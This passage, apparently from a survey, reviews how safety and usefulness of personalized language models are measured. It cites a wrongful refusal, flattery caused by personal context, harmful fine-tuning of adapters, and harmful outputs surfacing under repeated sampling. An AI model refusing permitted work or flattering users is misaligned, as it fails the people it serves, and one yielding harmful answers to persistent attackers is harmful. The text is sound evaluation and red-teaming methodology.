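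They also compared two judges on the models trained on Alpaca, where single-letter answers were unlikely. Llama Guard decides whether a response is unsafe, while the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench, one of the four collections, decides whether the model complied. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a harmful request without giving dangerous help. The two judges agreed more on the larger models. On Llama-1B, harmfulness often fell between the first and last pass while compliance rose, so the choice of judge could change the conclusion about whether training made the model safer.

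The choice of requests mattered as much. After maths training, Llama-8B was much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful. Both results may be right, since the two sets contain different kinds of requests, and pooling them would hide the increase in harmfulness. A provider should report results for each set separately and include requests like those its own users might make.

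The study did not measure how often models refuse harmless requests. The fourth collection, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 harmful prompts, but the study used only the harmful ones. A model that refused everything except maths problems would have scored perfectly on both axes, even though it would refuse to help Marta with the real leak.

### Studies that measure both sides

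Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure safety and usefulness together. They told several models that the user had one of 31 identities, such as "a minor" or "a senior citizen", and plotted the models' safety scores for each identity against their accuracy on general knowledge. In their example of a wrongful refusal, a model told that the user was Muslim declined to calculate the profit on a renovated house, on the grounds that flipping houses promotes illegal activity.

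They summarized the spread across identities as

PB = √( average over u of ‖f(u) − μ‖² )

where f(u) holds the safety and accuracy scores for identity u, and μ is the average over all identities. The open models scored between 1.63 and 4.76. A low score is good, but it can hide a lot. If 30 identities had identical scores and the 31st were 20 points less safe, PB would be only 3.5, well inside that range. It would be zero for a model that was equally dangerous to everyone. Evenness can also come at everybody's expense. The best of four prompts telling Llama-3.1-8B to treat users alike cut PB from 3.53 to 1.84, but Vijjini and colleagues found that such prompts often lowered accuracy.

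In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) personalized more deeply than a one-line identity allows, by training a separate reward model on each user's actual preferences. They tested the models before and after personalization on RewardBench, which includes tests of safety and reasoning. On two of three datasets, the models got much better at predicting their users' choices but lost up to 20% on safety and reasoning. On the third, where users mostly agreed with one another, prediction and benchmark scores changed little.

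This is the best evidence so far that a personal reward model like Marta's can learn to undervalue safe responses. But both datasets that showed losses were synthetic, with simulated users who never contradicted themselves. Each had only six or eight users, with thousands of comparisons per user, far more than Marta will ever supply. Dong and colleagues also tested only the reward models, so we don't know how many harmful answers an assistant trained on those rewards would give.

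For assistants with memories, personalization is usually measured by recall. When Guo and colleagues added their reminder not to use personal details as an excuse, the size of the drop in recall depended on how they scored it. With Amem, the F1 score fell by 19%, but a stricter score based on matching words fell by 37%. Good recall also doesn't guarantee that the user benefits, because an assistant can remember everything about Marta and still write letters she dislikes.

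Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models for three milder harms: needless personal references, a narrower range of suggestions, and flattery. Their design is worth copying because they ran every question with no personal context, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both, which shows which component caused the harm. Personal context worsened the three problems by an average of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, respectively. For the narrowing test, they listed the suggestions useful to each of 50 personas and counted how many the assistant left out, so omitting useless suggestions didn't count as a failure.

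However, their memories deliberately contained nothing that would help answer the question, so the test could hardly measure the benefit of memory. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* uses PersistBench, which is better in this respect because it includes 100 cases in which the model should use its memories, alongside 400 in which memories may leak into unrelated answers or encourage flattery.

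In the closest experiment on small personal adapters, *Does Personalization Break Trust?* (2026) tested classifiers rather than a chatbot. The classifiers match a request to a list of known commands and should reject anything else. After LoRA training on a few personal examples, they became worse at telling unknown requests from known ones on all five datasets. Their scores fell by 0.055 to 0.258, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rejecting an unknown command isn't the same as refusing a harmful one, so this is only suggestive evidence about safety. The paper also cites a finding that apparent differences between LoRA methods can largely come from differences in learning rate, which is a reason to tune every method equally before comparing them.

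None of these studies trains adapters for many real people and then reports both the gain on held-out preferences and the rate of harmful answers.

### Reporting the worst users

A provider whose 1,000 assistants each answer 1% of harmful requests has the same average as one with 990 assistants that answer none and ten that answer all of them. Averaging over only the worst 1% of users separates the two, giving 1% for the first provider and 100% for the second. *SHARP* (2026) applies this kind of statistic to prompts rather than users, covering the worst 5%, and found that models with similar average risk could differ widely in the tail.

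Measuring the tail takes more care than measuring the mean. If the first provider tests each assistant on 100 harmful requests, its ten worst assistants will appear to answer about 4.4% of them by chance alone, even though every assistant's true rate is 1%. The provider should therefore identify the worst assistants with one set of requests and measure them again with another. If their rate falls back to 1%, the first result was noise, but if it stays high, their adapters need repair.

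Error bars must account for variation across users as well as requests. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) resamples its users 2,000 times and reports how much the result varies. This measures the variation due to which users were in the study, but not the variation from retraining the adapters. It also can't reveal kinds of users who are missing from the sample. If 1% of users have unsafe adapters, a study of 100 users has about a 37% chance of including none of them.

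Personalization gains should also be measured separately for different kinds of users. In *UXBench Pro*, expressive users preferred the response written with their profile 62.8% of the time, but users who gave little feedback preferred it only 38.1% of the time, and silent users 39.5%. These two groups made up nearly two-thirds of the population, so the overall figure was 45.2%, slightly worse than no personalization. *PAFO* (2026) also argues that average accuracy is not enough to judge personalization. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the method with the best average accuracy only partly served a user who disagreed with the majority two-thirds of the time, while that user's own reward model did well.

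Reporting the personalization gain and retained safety together for each user would help a provider decide whether to keep that user's adapter on. An adapter that doesn't benefit the user still carries some risk, and the provider can switch it off.

### Safety against attacker effort

A single attack success rate also leaves out how many times the user tried. Suppose assistant A has a 2% chance of answering any harmful request each time someone sends it, while assistant B always answers 5% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest. A looks safer on the first attempt, but after three attempts it has answered 5.9% of the requests, and after 50 it has answered 64%, while B is still at 5%. Which assistant is safer depends on whether the provider is worried about users who ask once or users who keep trying.

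*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports a model that refused a harmful prompt when it always chose its most likely next word, so it would have passed an ordinary test. When the model sampled its words instead, 3 of 16 responses were harmful. At that rate, another 16 responses would have a 96% chance of including at least one harmful one. Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate, but even if the true rate of harmful responses were as low as 4%, which is possible, that chance would be nearly half.

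Plain sampling is too slow for measuring very rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead builds an unsafe version of the model that readily produces harmful responses, and uses it to estimate how often the original would produce them. The method needs access to the weights, which a provider has, but applying it to a million adapters would be a lot of work.

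For a user who supplies training data, the horizontal axis could measure effort in harmful examples or training steps instead of attempts. The 72-run test of hardened models measured harmfulness at 21 points during the attack, which gives this kind of curve. A provider could report how much effort it takes to reach, say, 10% attack success, both for a user who doesn't know about the defence and for one who does. The methods on such a chart should all have the same personalization gain, because otherwise the one that learned least from its users will tend to look the most robust.
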